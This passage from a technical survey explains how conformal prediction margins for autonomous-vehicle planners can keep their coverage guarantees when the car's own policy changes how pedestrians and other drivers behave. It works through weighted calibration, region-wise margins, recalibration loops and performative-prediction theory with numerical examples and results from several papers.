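The recorded history must also include everything that both influenced the old policy's decisions and is related to how people behave. Suppose the recordings come from a human driver who creeps forward only after a pedestrian waves the car on, and nobody recorded the waving. The creeping episodes would show unusually calm pedestrians, and a car that creeps without an invitation would meet different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues assume there are no such hidden causes. Their method has exact coverage for any sample size if the old policy's action probabilities are known.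 If engineers must estimate those probabilities, as they would for human drivers, the proof covers only the limit of large samples.

### Overlap, and what it costs

Weighting works only if the old policy had some chance of doing whatever the new policy will do. Most planners described so far are deterministic. A model predictive controller, for example, computes one best action for each situation, so wherever a new controller would choose a different action, the denominator of the ratio is zero and no recording shows what would happen next. This agrees with the earlier finding that episodes at r = 2 cannot be used to distinguish people who react from people who don't. Weighting doesn't remove that limit, since in the example it relied on the 20% of episodes in which the old car crept.

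Engineers can create overlap by adding some randomness to the car's actions, but the ratio multiplies across steps and grows quickly. Suppose the old policy brakes with probability 50% at each of 50 steps and the new one with probability 55%. An episode in which the car brakes at every step has a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If the new episode has this weight, a finite 90% margin requires the calibration weights to total at least nine times that. Since the weights average 1, this takes about 1,057 episodes instead of the usual 9.

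An episode that extreme is very unlikely, but the number of recordings needed typically also grows exponentially with the number of steps, as Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of this problem across the sciences. The effective number of episodes is roughly the actual number divided by the average squared weight. If the new policy brakes with probability 60% instead of 50% at each of 50 steps, the average squared weight is 1.04⁵⁰, or 7.1, so 1,000 recordings are equivalent to about 140 from the new policy. At 70% it is 1.16⁵⁰, or about 1,670, and 1,000 recordings are equivalent to less than one.

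Randomising a single choice per encounter, such as whether to creep, keeps the weights small, but the car running the earlier policy then has to creep toward people in a randomly chosen fifth of encounters. This is the kind of exposure the engineers wanted to avoid by reusing data.

### Predicting everyone's path under a new policy

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) applied the cancellation to groups of interacting agents. Its method, MA-COPP, uses the first part of an episode, run under the old policy, to predict a region for the paths of all agents after the ego agent switches to the new policy.

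Kuipers and colleagues want to predict only positions, but they include the ego agent's future actions in the sequence to be predicted. Different actions could lead to the same positions, so a ratio for positions alone would again depend on the unknown response. Including the actions makes the ratio exact, and they can drop the actions once the region is complete.

Another difficulty is that w_new depends on the ego agent's future actions. Computing the exact region would require testing every possible future separately, and for three agents over 12 steps each future consists of 72 numbers. MA-COPP instead uses a single weight for all futures, the largest weight of any future in the exact region. A larger w_new can only widen the margin, so the simplified region contains the exact one and keeps its coverage.

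MA-COPP looks for that largest weight by simulating futures with a learned model of the other agents and taking the largest weight among those that pass the conformal test. If the search misses the true maximum, coverage can fall below the target. An upper limit computed from the action probabilities alone would be safe but too large to be useful. In one experiment, the new policy can make a rare action about 4.9 times as likely as before, which over 12 steps gives a limit of almost 200 million.

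In that experiment, three simulated agents cooperate to cover three landmarks without colliding. The new policy makes one of them choose "down" in an extra 10% to 30% of its decisions. The target coverage for the prediction regions was 95%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short even at the smallest change, and by up to 20 percentage points at larger ones. MA-COPP met the target when the extra share was at most 20%, and fell somewhat below it at larger shares. Up to 6.6% of MA-COPP's regions were infinite.

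The second experiment is a car race with one ego car and two opponents, predicted four steps ahead. The old policy took random actions 20% of the time, and the new policy that differed most from it took them 70% of the time. For that new policy, ordinary calibration covered 93.0%, while MA-COPP covered 95.5% with regions about 10% wider. The opponents followed fixed lines around the track, so the race provides little evidence about reactions. The search also used the true simulator instead of a learned model. Kuipers and colleagues mention that under greater shifts the ratio can explode and the regions can become trivial, but they left those results out for lack of space.

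### Choosing the policy with the same data

MA-COPP predicts what will happen under a new policy chosen in advance, but a planner would normally use the prediction to decide how to drive. In the example, people stay within 0.78 metres in 90% of episodes if the car creeps half the time. If the planner uses this margin to decide when creeping is acceptable, the car will no longer creep half the time, and the margin will have been calculated for a policy it isn't following.

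A related problem arises when engineers calculate the weighted risk of many policies and pick the boldest one that seems safe. As with the 20 candidates tested by counting failures, the policies most likely to be chosen are those that by chance look safer than they are. Statisticians had already dealt with *feedback covariate shift*, in which the distribution of new data depends on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers this case among others. But Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that such results apply to policies chosen without looking at the prediction sets. Using the sets to choose the policy adds a dependence that the proofs don't cover.

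Their own method makes the choice part of the calibration. It needs a safe policy π₀, whose risk is already below the tolerated level α, and an optimised policy π₁ that may be too risky. It blends them by limiting how much more likely than π₀ the result may make any action:

π_β(a | x) is proportional to the smaller of π₁(a | x) and β·π₀(a | x).

Here x is the situation and a is the action. A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy. Calibration then proceeds as follows:

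1. Start with the smallest β and weight the safe policy's recorded losses as if π_β had produced them.
2. Add the new episode with the largest weight it could have and the largest possible loss, B.
3. If the weighted average loss is at most α, increase β a little and repeat.
4. Stop at the first β that fails and use the last one that passed.

In the running example, suppose the loss is 1 when a pedestrian strays more than half a metre from the forecast, and 0 otherwise. The loss is 1 in 10% of the encounters where the car holds back and 49% of those where it creeps. The safe policy creeps in 10% of encounters and the optimised one in 90%, so their risks are about 14% and 45%. If the engineers tolerate a risk of 20% and have plenty of data, the search stops at β = 0.35, and the car creeps in 26% of encounters.

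The direction of the search matters because risk need not rise steadily with β. It could pass the limit and come down again, and a search that began with the boldest policy might stop at a β that looks acceptable only by luck. Starting from the safe side reduces this danger but doesn't remove the dependence between data and choice. The theorem accounts for what is left:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

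where ε measures how unstable the choice is: the average relative change in β when one calibration episode replaces another. For α = 0.1 and B = 1, an average change of 5% raises the bound from 10% to 14.5%. With many calibration episodes, one replacement should matter little. The exact weights require a sum over every possible ordering of the data, which is too slow to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

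None of the experiments involves people and vehicles. In one, a language model proposed sequences for a test problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. The new method kept it near the chosen level, and moderate limits (α above 0.6) led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, run on three datasets, an algorithm chose which data to learn from. The method kept constraint violations at the target of 20% while prediction errors fell. A third experiment, on medical question answering, tested a related procedure that adjusts a filter on the answers rather than the policy.

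The method assumes that the environment is stationary. People can still respond to a car in any way during an encounter if x is the scene at the start and a is the car's whole plan, because their response is then part of the loss. The assumption excludes responses that outlast the encounter, such as residents learning that the car now creeps and starting to cross elsewhere. A weighted recording can't show these responses, because the people in it had met only the old policy.

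The new and old policies must also still overlap. The limit β keeps the weights from growing too large by keeping the new policy close to the old, safe one, so a manoeuvre that the old policy almost never tried stays rare.

### Allowing for a shift of limited size

When the car's past actions were deterministic, or nobody recorded their probabilities, the engineers can't compute the ratio. They may still be willing to assume that the scores change only so much. The usual measure is the *total-variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most v, then for any margin r

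P_new(s ≤ r) ≥ P_old(s ≤ r) − v.

A margin that covers 1 − α + v of the old episodes therefore covers at least 1 − α of the new ones. For α = 0.1 and a shift of v = 0.04, the engineers use the 94% quantile instead of the 90% quantile. With 99 episodes, this is the 94th smallest score. If the shift may be 0.1 or more, they need the 100% quantile or beyond, and no finite margin is enough.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) develops a general theory that does not need the likelihood ratio, which engineers must know exactly or approximate well to use the earlier weighted method. They can give more weight to the episodes they consider most relevant, and the loss of coverage depends on how far the distributions differ.

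The correction is simple but crude, because total variation ignores how far the deviations shift. If every pedestrian used to stray exactly 10 centimetres and now strays 11, the total-variation distance is 1, its maximum, although one more centimetre of margin would be enough. In the invented pedestrian example, lowering r from 2 metres to 0.5 produces a total-variation distance of 0.43. The correction then gives no finite margin for a 90% guarantee, although 0.875 metres would be enough. The engineers could lower r only to about 1.78 metres before the correction stopped giving a finite margin.

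They would also have to know v, which they can't learn from recordings at r = 2 because it describes behaviour that nobody has observed yet. The methods below differ mainly in where they get a value for v.

### A margin for each kind of plan

*Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the shift before bounding it. Its neural network takes the car's planned actions as input, along with the current positions of the car and pedestrian, so it can forecast that a pedestrian will hesitate if the car speeds up. The margin then has to cover only the network's errors in predicting the reaction.

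Wang and colleagues divide the possible inputs into regions, such as plans at 14 to 15 metres per second, and calibrate in each region separately. Because each region has its own margin, a new policy can visit the regions in different proportions without weakening the guarantee. The new policy may also favour different inputs within a region, which can shift the distribution of errors there. To bound this shift, they make a *Lipschitz assumption* that the total-variation distance between the error distributions at two inputs is at most L times the distance between the inputs. If Δ is the largest distance between inputs in a region, the region's error distribution shifts by at most LΔ. With a tolerated failure rate γ, the margin is the 1 − γ + LΔ quantile of that region's errors, provided that LΔ is less than γ.

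For example, the experiments allow a 15% failure rate per step. If a region is one unit wide and L is 0.1 per unit, the margin is the 95% quantile. If L is 0.15 or more, the region has to be smaller. Smaller regions need more data because each must contain enough calibration episodes. The experiments used 200,000 calibration samples.

The method still requires the old policy to have visited every region that the new one will use, but not to have taken exactly the same actions, because it assumes that people respond similarly to similar actions. This assumption suits people who adjust gradually, such as someone in a corridor who steps further aside the closer a robot comes. It fails where people switch abruptly between behaviors. For example, many pedestrians may change from crossing to waiting at a certain car speed, and a small L cannot describe that jump. Wang and colleagues acknowledge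 this and suggest using a larger L near such boundaries. They also suggest estimating L from recorded data or deriving it from the limits on how people can move. However, data can support an estimate only where the car has already driven, and physical limits constrain how fast a person can change direction but not how many people will.

The margin depends on the plan's region and the plan depends on the margin, so the planner has to iterate. It plans with one set of margins, looks up the margins for the resulting plan, and plans again. If the latest plan violates its own margins, the planner goes back to the last plan that satisfied its own.

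This search reintroduces the selection problem. The planner favors regions with small margins, and some margins are small only because the calibration errors there happened to be small. The new policy therefore depends on the calibration data, but the theorem assumes it does not. With hundreds of thousands of samples the effect is probably slight, but it would matter more if there were many regions with few samples each.

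In the experiments, a car drives through a crossing among one, five or nine simulated pedestrians. The pedestrian model, which earlier researchers had validated on real data, includes a force from the vehicle. The table compares the method with the adaptive margin of Dixit and colleagues over 200 runs in each setting.

| Pedestrians | Adaptive margin: success | Adaptive margin: speed | Region-wise margin: success | Region-wise margin: speed |
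|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 9.6 m/s | 99.5% | 12.5 m/s |
| 5 | 92.5% | 7.0 m/s | 99.5% | 8.4 m/s |
| 9 | 93.5% | 6.4 m/s | 100% | 7.4 m/s |

The car was safer and faster with the region-wise margin. With air resistance added to the car's motion, both methods succeeded in every run, and the region-wise one was again faster. By the Clopper–Pearson method, one failure in 200 runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 2.35%. Planning took 105 to 117 milliseconds on average in the runs in the table, slightly longer than the 100 milliseconds between control updates.

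A further test varied L. With L = 0, which is ordinary calibration within each region, about 3.5% of runs ended in a collision. As L increased, the margins grew and the rate fell to 0.3%. Larger regions had the opposite effect, because they mixed the few fast and unpredictable approaches with many slow ones, which made the margin too small for the fast ones. These results show that the correction makes the car more careful in the right places, but not that anyone could have chosen the right L beforehand. A force-based pedestrian model also probably satisfies the smoothness assumption better than real people do.

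### Widening the margin after a surprise

A car could also keep the ordinary margin until another vehicle behaves unexpectedly. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, Prashar's (2024) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a planner that compares its recent forecasts with what other vehicles did. If the error for a vehicle exceeds a calibrated threshold, the planner treats that vehicle as interacting with the car and widens the margin.

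The thesis measures the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of total variation. With enough data, the margin is then always finite. Keeping 90% coverage requires roughly the 95% quantile at a divergence of 0.02 and the 99% quantile at a divergence of 0.14.

The planner can't estimate the divergence from one vehicle's behaviour in a single encounter, so Prashar assumes a formula for how the car's presence enlarges the forecast errors:

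new error = old error / (1 − 0.2·exp(−d²/128)),

where d is the distance between the vehicles, in metres. At 8 metres the errors grow by about 14%, and they never grow by more than 25%. The planner applies the formula to the calibration errors, estimates the divergence between the original and enlarged errors, and derives the margin from that. If the formula were right, multiplying the old margin by the same factor would be enough. The detour through the divergence allows for other changes of similar size, but the size itself is a guess about how drivers react.

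Prashar tested the planner in a simulator that had learned traffic behaviour from recordings in Boston and Singapore, with a coverage target of 80%.

| Margin | Coverage | Average smallest distance | Time steps in collision or off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 70% | 0.27 m | 22% |
| Widened after a surprise | 77% | 0.39 m | 16% |
| Always set for a large shift | 93% | 0.43 m | 24% |

Widening the margin recovered most of the lost coverage. The permanently large margin had the best coverage but the worst driving, because the car often had no room between neighbouring vehicles and left the road. All the failure rates are high for a car. Prashar created unfamiliar behaviour by changing the other vehicles' speeds by up to 20% and placing new vehicles near the car every four seconds, so much of the shift in the test came from the experimenter rather than from the car's driving.

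### Shifts that come from outside

A shift from outside is easier to prepare for. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, consider changes such as heavier traffic or poorer visibility, which the car can observe before it plans. They train a generative model on several environments, each labelled with an observable quantity. When the car observes a new value of that quantity, the model generates artificial forecast errors for it, and the planner calibrates on those errors.

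The artificial errors won't match the real ones exactly, so the margin also allows for a limited difference between the two. Rahaman and colleagues write, "Without any prior knowledge, it is not possible to know the distribution shift". They therefore estimate the limit on this difference from a few episodes in the new environment or from the generative model's errors on held-out data. If there are no data from the new environment, they use data from the most similar known ones.

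The experiments used a simulated two-lane corridor where two other agents headed for goals that shifted a little further in each of ten environments. The generative model learned from five of the environments and used the agents' average sideways speed, which the ego agent measured briefly before planning. The robust margins kept coverage at the 90% target and safety near 100% in all ten environments. A margin calibrated in a single environment led to frequent violations when the ego agent planned only once, and to fewer when it kept replanning.

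The margin that engineers choose doesn't change how fog looks to the car, so they can collect foggy episodes with a cautious policy before relaxing it. But they can only collect people's reactions to a bolder policy by running that policy. The model could treat the policy as the observable quantity and interpolate between policies that the engineers have tried, but this again assumes that people's behaviour changes smoothly with the policy. A policy bolder than all the tested ones would also lie outside the data. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the ego agent's behaviour to future work.

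### Calibrating against the worst reachable state

No bound on the shift is needed if the calibration already covers the worst case that any policy could encounter. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) applies this idea to a robot that navigates around obstacles using a learned vision system. A new planner takes the robot to different places, which changes the vision system's errors, as with the camera errors discussed earlier.

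The solution is to score whole environments instead of trips. A room's score is the largest error the vision system makes from any position a planner could reach in it. If the calibration rooms and the new room are exchangeable, their worst errors are too, and ordinary conformal prediction gives a margin that covers the worst error in the new room with probability 1−α. The engineers can then change the planner's settings without calibrating again, because no route can lead to an error larger than the worst one.

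This strong result needs few assumptions, and the engineers can obtain all the information it requires. Furniture doesn't react to the robot, so they can place a real or simulated camera at as many positions in the same room as they like. The drawback is that the margin must be large enough for the worst viewpoint, even if the robot rarely goes there.

With pedestrians, the score would have to be the largest deviation that the same person would show under any policy, which is the maximum of s(ω, π) over all π, where ω is the person's random draw. These maxima are exchangeable however people react, so the proof still holds. But engineers can observe each person's response to only one policy, and the maximum depends on the responses to all of them. For the invented pedestrians, the worst case is a car that keeps no extra margin, and the resulting margin of 1.0 metre would be valid for every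 policy in the example. To measure it, the engineers would have to drive near people with no extra margin or rely on a simulator to predict how people would react.

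## Repeating calibration until the margin stops changing

Engineers who cannot predict how people will react to a new margin can put it into use, record new episodes and calibrate again. In the invented example, when the margin in use is r metres, covering 90% of pedestrians requires a margin of at least T(r) = 1.0 − 0.25r metres. Suppose the engineers start at 2 metres, record enough episodes in each round to make sampling error negligible, and then adopt T(r) as the next margin.

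| Round | Margin in use | Margin needed for 90% | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 m | 0.500 m | 100% |
| 1 | 0.500 m | 0.875 m | 51.4% |
| 2 | 0.875 m | 0.781 m | 100% |
| 3 | 0.781 m | 0.805 m | 87.4% |
| 4 | 0.805 m | 0.799 m | 90.7% |
| 5 | 0.799 m | 0.800 m | 89.8% |

The margin approaches 0.8 metres, which is a *fixed point* because recalibrating on data collected with that margin gives the same margin again. Each round, the difference between the margin and 0.8 shrinks to a quarter of its previous size and changes sign, so coverage falls short in every other round. The later shortfalls are tiny, but in round 1 nearly half of the pedestrians leave the margin. Proving that the process converges therefore doesn't prove that the car is safe during the earlier rounds.

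Adding some slack in each round helps, but it doesn't prevent a coverage failure at the first step, where the margin changes most. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, retrain a model against the worst distribution in a set around the latest one, and prove that this converges too. A rough counterpart for the margin is to add 10 centimetres to every measured quantile. The margins are then 2, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.86 metres, and they approach 0.88 metres in later rounds. Coverage fails only at the first step, where it drops to 64%.

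### Stable and optimal

The theory behind this loop is performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it is later used on. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals, which can be stated using D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ, and ℓ(z; θ), the loss of θ on data point z. A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if it minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ_S), so that all models are compared on the data θ_S produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ), so that each model is evaluated on the data it produces itself.

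The theory applies to margins because a quantile also minimises a loss. The 90% quantile is the best margin if each metre of deviation beyond the margin is penalised nine times as heavily as each metre of unused margin. Calibration therefore trains a model whose only parameter is the margin, and recalibration retrains it.

Retraining can find only stable models, and these may perform poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable points converge to the model with the highest loss on its own data. The engineers want the smallest margin r that satisfies r ≥ T(r). In the running example, this is the fixed point, 0.8 metres, because T falls as r grows.

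Suppose instead that pedestrians act more boldly around a hesitant car. They need a margin of 0.3 metres if the car's margin is at most 0.4, and 1.0 metre if it is at least 0.9, with the needed margin rising linearly in between. Engineers who start at 2 metres then go to 1.0 metre and stay there, while those who start with no margin go to 0.3 metres and stay there. Both margins are stable and cover 90% of people, but the 0.3-metre margin wastes much less space. Engineers could not tell from recordings made at 1.0 metre that a better margin exists.

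### The loop by Binny and Dixit

Binny and Dixit apply retraining to the margins of a model predictive controller:

1. Drive with the current margins, which are zero at the start, and record K episodes.
2. For each look-ahead time, take the largest forecast error in each episode as its score, and find the conformal quantile of the K scores.
3. Set the new margin to (1−γ) times the old one plus γ times the measured quantile. The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls the smoothing, and γ = 1 means none.
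4. Repeat until the margins change by less than a small tolerance.

Without smoothing, each round applies two maps. CP maps a distribution of episodes D to a margin q, and F maps a margin to the distribution of episodes that occur when the car uses it. The next distribution is therefore F(CP(D)), and the aim is to find a D for which F(CP(D)) = D. The coverage guarantee then holds separately for each look-ahead time.

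The convergence theorem measures the change between distributions by the *Wasserstein distance* W₁, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It assumes a limit on each map:

|CP(D₁) − CP(D₂)| ≤ L_CP · W₁(D₁, D₂)

W₁(F(q₁), F(q₂)) ≤ L_MPC · |q₁ − q₂|

Together, the two bounds imply that one round multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most L_CP · L_MPC. If this product is below 1, the round is a *contraction*, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the loop has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting point.

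Binny and Dixit justify the second limit by arguing that a small change in the margin changes the plan only a little if the planner's cost is strongly convex and its constraints vary smoothly. But F also includes people's reaction to the changed plan, which no property of the planner's cost can limit. The plan may also change abruptly, for example from passing on a pedestrian's left to passing on the right.

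If the reaction is stronger, T may no longer be a contraction. For example, T(r) = 1.8 − 1.25r has the same fixed point of 0.8 metres, but each round increases the distance from it by a quarter. Starting at 1 metre, the engineers get 0.55, 1.11, 0.41, 1.29, 0.19 and 1.56 metres. The formula then gives a negative quantile, which is impossible, so the margin becomes zero. From then on it alternates between 0 and 1.8 metres, so the car drives with no margin in every other round even though a safe margin exists.

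Smoothing can make this loop converge. It multiplies the margin's distance from 0.8 metres by 1 − 2.25γ each round. This factor is −0.8 for γ = 0.8, so the loop converges, and −1.025 for γ = 0.9, so it diverges. Binny and Dixit use these two values in their main simulations and acknowledge that smoothing requires some tuning. If γ were below 0.44 and the margin started above 0.8 metres, the margin would come down without ever becoming too small. But engineers would have to know the slope of T to choose such a γ, and updates that stay safe at every step depend on this kind of knowledge.

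### Two and three vehicles

In the simulations, vehicles start on a circle and head for points roughly opposite, so their paths cross near the middle. Each vehicle forecasts the others' motion with a neural network and plans with model predictive control. Only the ego vehicle has calibrated margins in the first study, while all three vehicles have them in the second. A run succeeds if the ego vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collide.

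Binny and Dixit compare four methods: no margin, a margin calibrated once on 1,000 episodes, a margin recalibrated in four rounds of 250 episodes, and the same recalibration with the forecasting network also retrained in each round. They allow up to 15% of positions to fall outside the margin with two vehicles, and up to 10% with three.

| Vehicles | Method | Misses | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
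| 2 | No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 2 | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Calibrating only once made the margin far too large with two vehicles, so the ego vehicle took long detours or got stuck in a deadlock. With three vehicles, the margins were too small and failed four times as often as allowed. The shift in behavior with three vehicles was not only a reaction, because the other two vehicles had also adopted new margins.

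The paper's headline improvement in success rate of up to 9.6% is relative. It comes from the three-vehicle study, where the rate rose 8.5 percentage points, from 88.5% to 97.0%, and it required retraining the network as well as recalibrating. Recalibration alone cut misses from 40% to 11% in that study, but its success rate was slightly lower than with a single calibration. With two vehicles, recalibration alone raised the success rate by six points.

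As in the invented example, recalibration alone made the two-vehicle margin too large at first, then too small, before it settled. The share of misses was 0.2% in the first round, 16.6% in the second, and then about 12%. The collision rate rose from zero to 6.5%, then fell to 2.5% and 0.5%. To start the recalibration loop, the ego vehicle had to drive without any margin, and 42.5% of those runs ended in a collision, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

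With three vehicles, the loop met its stopping rule after four rounds, but the margins began to change again when the researchers kept it running. They swung more with less smoothing. Binny and Dixit conclude that the fixed point is unstable. A contraction cannot have an unstable fixed point, so the theorem's conditions cannot all hold in this simulation. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that the loop has converged.

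Engineers can stop at any round and test that round's margin on fresh episodes, as they would with any fixed policy. The final guarantee then does not rely on convergence.

### A tiny shift can move the margin by a metre

The limit on CP is also restrictive, because no finite L_CP holds for all distributions. Suppose the score is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 metre otherwise, perhaps because nine pedestrians in ten walk straight on and the tenth turns back. The 90% quantile is 0. If one pedestrian in a thousand switches from walking on to turning back, only 89.9% of scores are 0, and the 90% quantile becomes 1 metre. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.001 × 1 metre, or one millimetre, so the margin has moved a thousand times as far. Smaller switches make this ratio arbitrarily large.

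Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, and cite *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025). That paper considers shifts in which most of the probability moves by at most ε, while a share ρ may move anywhere. The worst possible new quantile is then

(old quantile at level 1 − α + ρ) + ε.

Rahaman and colleagues use the same formula for one of their robust margins. Only the second term behaves as the theorem requires. In the example, ε is 0, ρ is 0.001, and the old quantile at level 90.1% is 1 metre, so the cited formula itself gives the jump.

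One repair is to measure the shift by W∞, the largest distance that any of the probability has to move, instead of by the average distance. If nobody's score rises by more than 5 centimetres, the quantile can't rise by more than that either, so L_CP is 1. The limit on F must then also hold in W∞, which means no pedestrian may react much more strongly than the others.

Another repair requires enough scores near the quantile. It measures the shift by the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, which Binny and Dixit mention as an alternative. This is the largest difference, at any value, between the shares of scores below it before and after the shift. If the distance is κ and the density of scores near the quantile is at least m per metre, the quantile moves by at most κ/m. With m = 1 per metre and κ = 0.05, it moves by at most 5 centimetres.

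A minimum density m is not enough if W₁ still measures the shift, because the best possible bound on the change in the margin is then √(2W₁/m). An average movement of one millimetre could change the margin by 4.5 centimetres, and the ratio of the margin's change to the average movement again grows without limit as the movement shrinks.

The original convergence theorem by Perdomo and colleagues avoids such jumps by assuming that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. A quantile minimizes the average of a loss made of two straight lines. This average curves upwards only where there are scores, in proportion to their density, so assuming a minimum density prevents jumps in the same way.

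However, the margin can jump without a jump in coverage. Suppose the share of people who turn back falls evenly from 10.1% at a margin of 0 to 9.9% at a margin of 1 metre. Recalibration then alternates between 0 and 1 metre forever, and no fixed point exists. But coverage never drops below 89.9%, and a margin of half a metre gives exactly 90%. The loop is a poor way to find a safe margin here, even though many exist.

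### Reactions that are too strong or too slow

When the loop fails to contract, the engineers could still search for the fixed point of a single margin by bracketing it and repeatedly halving the interval, though some of the trials would be unsafe. This method no longer works when there are ten margins, one for each look-ahead time, and they influence one another. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game almost as soon as the contraction condition fails. They also show that any method may need a number of retraining rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. These are worst-case results, and the reactions of real pedestrians may be far simpler.

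Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the engineers randomise. The engineers run a learning method with *no regret*, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. They then pick at random among all the models it produced. This mixture is approximately stable, with no assumption about how people react. Gradient descent has no regret for any convex loss with bounded slope, including the loss used to estimate a quantile.

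For strongly convex losses, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round is also known to converge. A quantile's loss isn't strongly convex, but pooling the data still works in the example that diverged without it. With T(r) = 1.8 − 1.25r, evenly spread deviations and equally many episodes per round, pooling all rounds gives margins of 1.00, 0.55, 0.99, 0.87, 0.78 and 0.79 metres, after which the margin stays at about 0.80. The second margin, 0.55 metres, still covers only 44% of people.

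A stable mixture of margins is a weaker goal than a single stable margin. The car would draw a margin at random for each episode, and no fixed margin would do better on the data pooled across episodes. Someone who meets the car when it has drawn a small margin may still have a high risk of moving outside that margin. The long-run averages of adaptive methods have the same limitation.

Even a contracting loop needs more data as the reaction gets stronger. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study the case where people react to the forecasting model but not to the margin around its forecasts. The strength of the reaction is L, the largest total-variation shift per unit of change in the model. If L is below 1, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1−L)², so L = 0.5 requires 4 times as many episodes as L =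 0, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as many. If L is 1 or above, no method can guarantee coverage at the stable model for every possible reaction unless it sometimes gives prediction sets that rule nothing out.

The impossibility proof uses two imaginary populations. In one, an event such as a pedestrian crossing is always slightly more likely than the model forecasts, and in the other it is always slightly less likely. Each retraining moves the forecast a little toward the observed frequency, so the stable forecast is near certainty in the first population and near zero in the second. But at any single forecast, the populations differ so little that the available data aren't enough to distinguish them.

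The same amplification affects a margin if people need more room when the car gives them more. With T(r) = 0.08 + 0.9r, the fixed point is 0.8 metres, and an error of one centimetre in the measured quantile shifts it by ten centimetres. In the main example, people need less room when the car gives them more, so the same error shifts the fixed point by only 8 millimetres. Engineers therefore need to know both the direction and the strength of the reaction to judge how many episodes are enough.

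All these results assume that people's behaviour settles at once. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the distribution move gradually towards the one that a decision will eventually produce, so the latest data describe only an intermediate stage. The loop can then stop too early. If the engineers lower the margin from 2 metres to 0.5 and record the next episodes before anyone has adjusted, calibration gives 0.5 metres again, and the loop ends because the margin has stopped changing. Once pedestrians have adjusted to the smaller margin, they need 0.875 metres.

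### Drawing new scenarios in every round

Zhu and Han build the same loop for scenario programs. They look for a *self-consistent* plan θ*. If people behave as they do under θ*, then θ* has the lowest objective value of all plans that are safe with probability at least 1 − ε. In each round, the engineers deploy the current plan, record N paths, and find the plan with the lowest objective value among those that are safe against all N paths. Zhu and Han test the method on a filter that blocks malicious prompts to a language model.

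Zhu and Han's first theorem states that a self-consistent plan exists if people's behaviour changes continuously with the plan, a safe plan exists under every behaviour, and the possible plans form a closed, bounded and convex set. It also assumes that paths have zero probability of being exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. The proof relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also requires the set of optimal safe plans to be convex. Zhu and Han do not prove that it is, and it isn't always. For example, suppose half of the pedestrians are safe only when the car keeps left, half are safe only when it keeps right, and the tolerated risk is 50%. Either side is then acceptable, but driving down the middle is safe for nobody.

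The convergence theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each round has a single optimal plan. It also assumes a strongly convex cost, constraints that change gradually with the plan, and some plan that is safe with room to spare however people behave. The last assumption is that the probability that any given plan is safe changes by at most L_P per unit of change in the deployed plan. Zhu and Han conclude that the next plan then moves by at most K times as much as the current one, and that the loop converges if K is below 1. However, strong convexity normally limits only the square of that movement, so K < 1 is better treated as a separate assumption.

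With sampled paths, the sample size must also grow over time, but growth proportional to the logarithm of the round number is enough. Zhu and Han's result assumes that the plan based on samples approaches the exact solution as N grows. A plan that must be safe against every sampled path will instead approach one that is safe against everybody. In the pedestrian example with a tolerated risk of 10%, the loop would settle at 0.87 metres rather than 0.8. This is more cautious than necessary, and engineers could correct it by discarding a suitable share of the most extreme paths.

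In each round, the classical scenario theorem bounds the risk of the new plan θ_{t+1} only if people behave as they did under the old plan θ_t. The distribution of their behavior is guaranteed to be the same under both plans only at the fixed point, where the two plans are the same.

Before that, the assumption about L_P limits the difference. The true risk of the new plan is at most

ε + L_P · ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖.

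In the pedestrian example, L_P is 0.5 per metre, so a one-centimetre change in the margin adds at most half a percentage point to the risk. The first step of the scenario loop reduces the margin from 2 metres to 0.55, which could add up to 72.5 points. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing for the round in which the car changes its behaviour most.

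## Carrying a guarantee across a policy change

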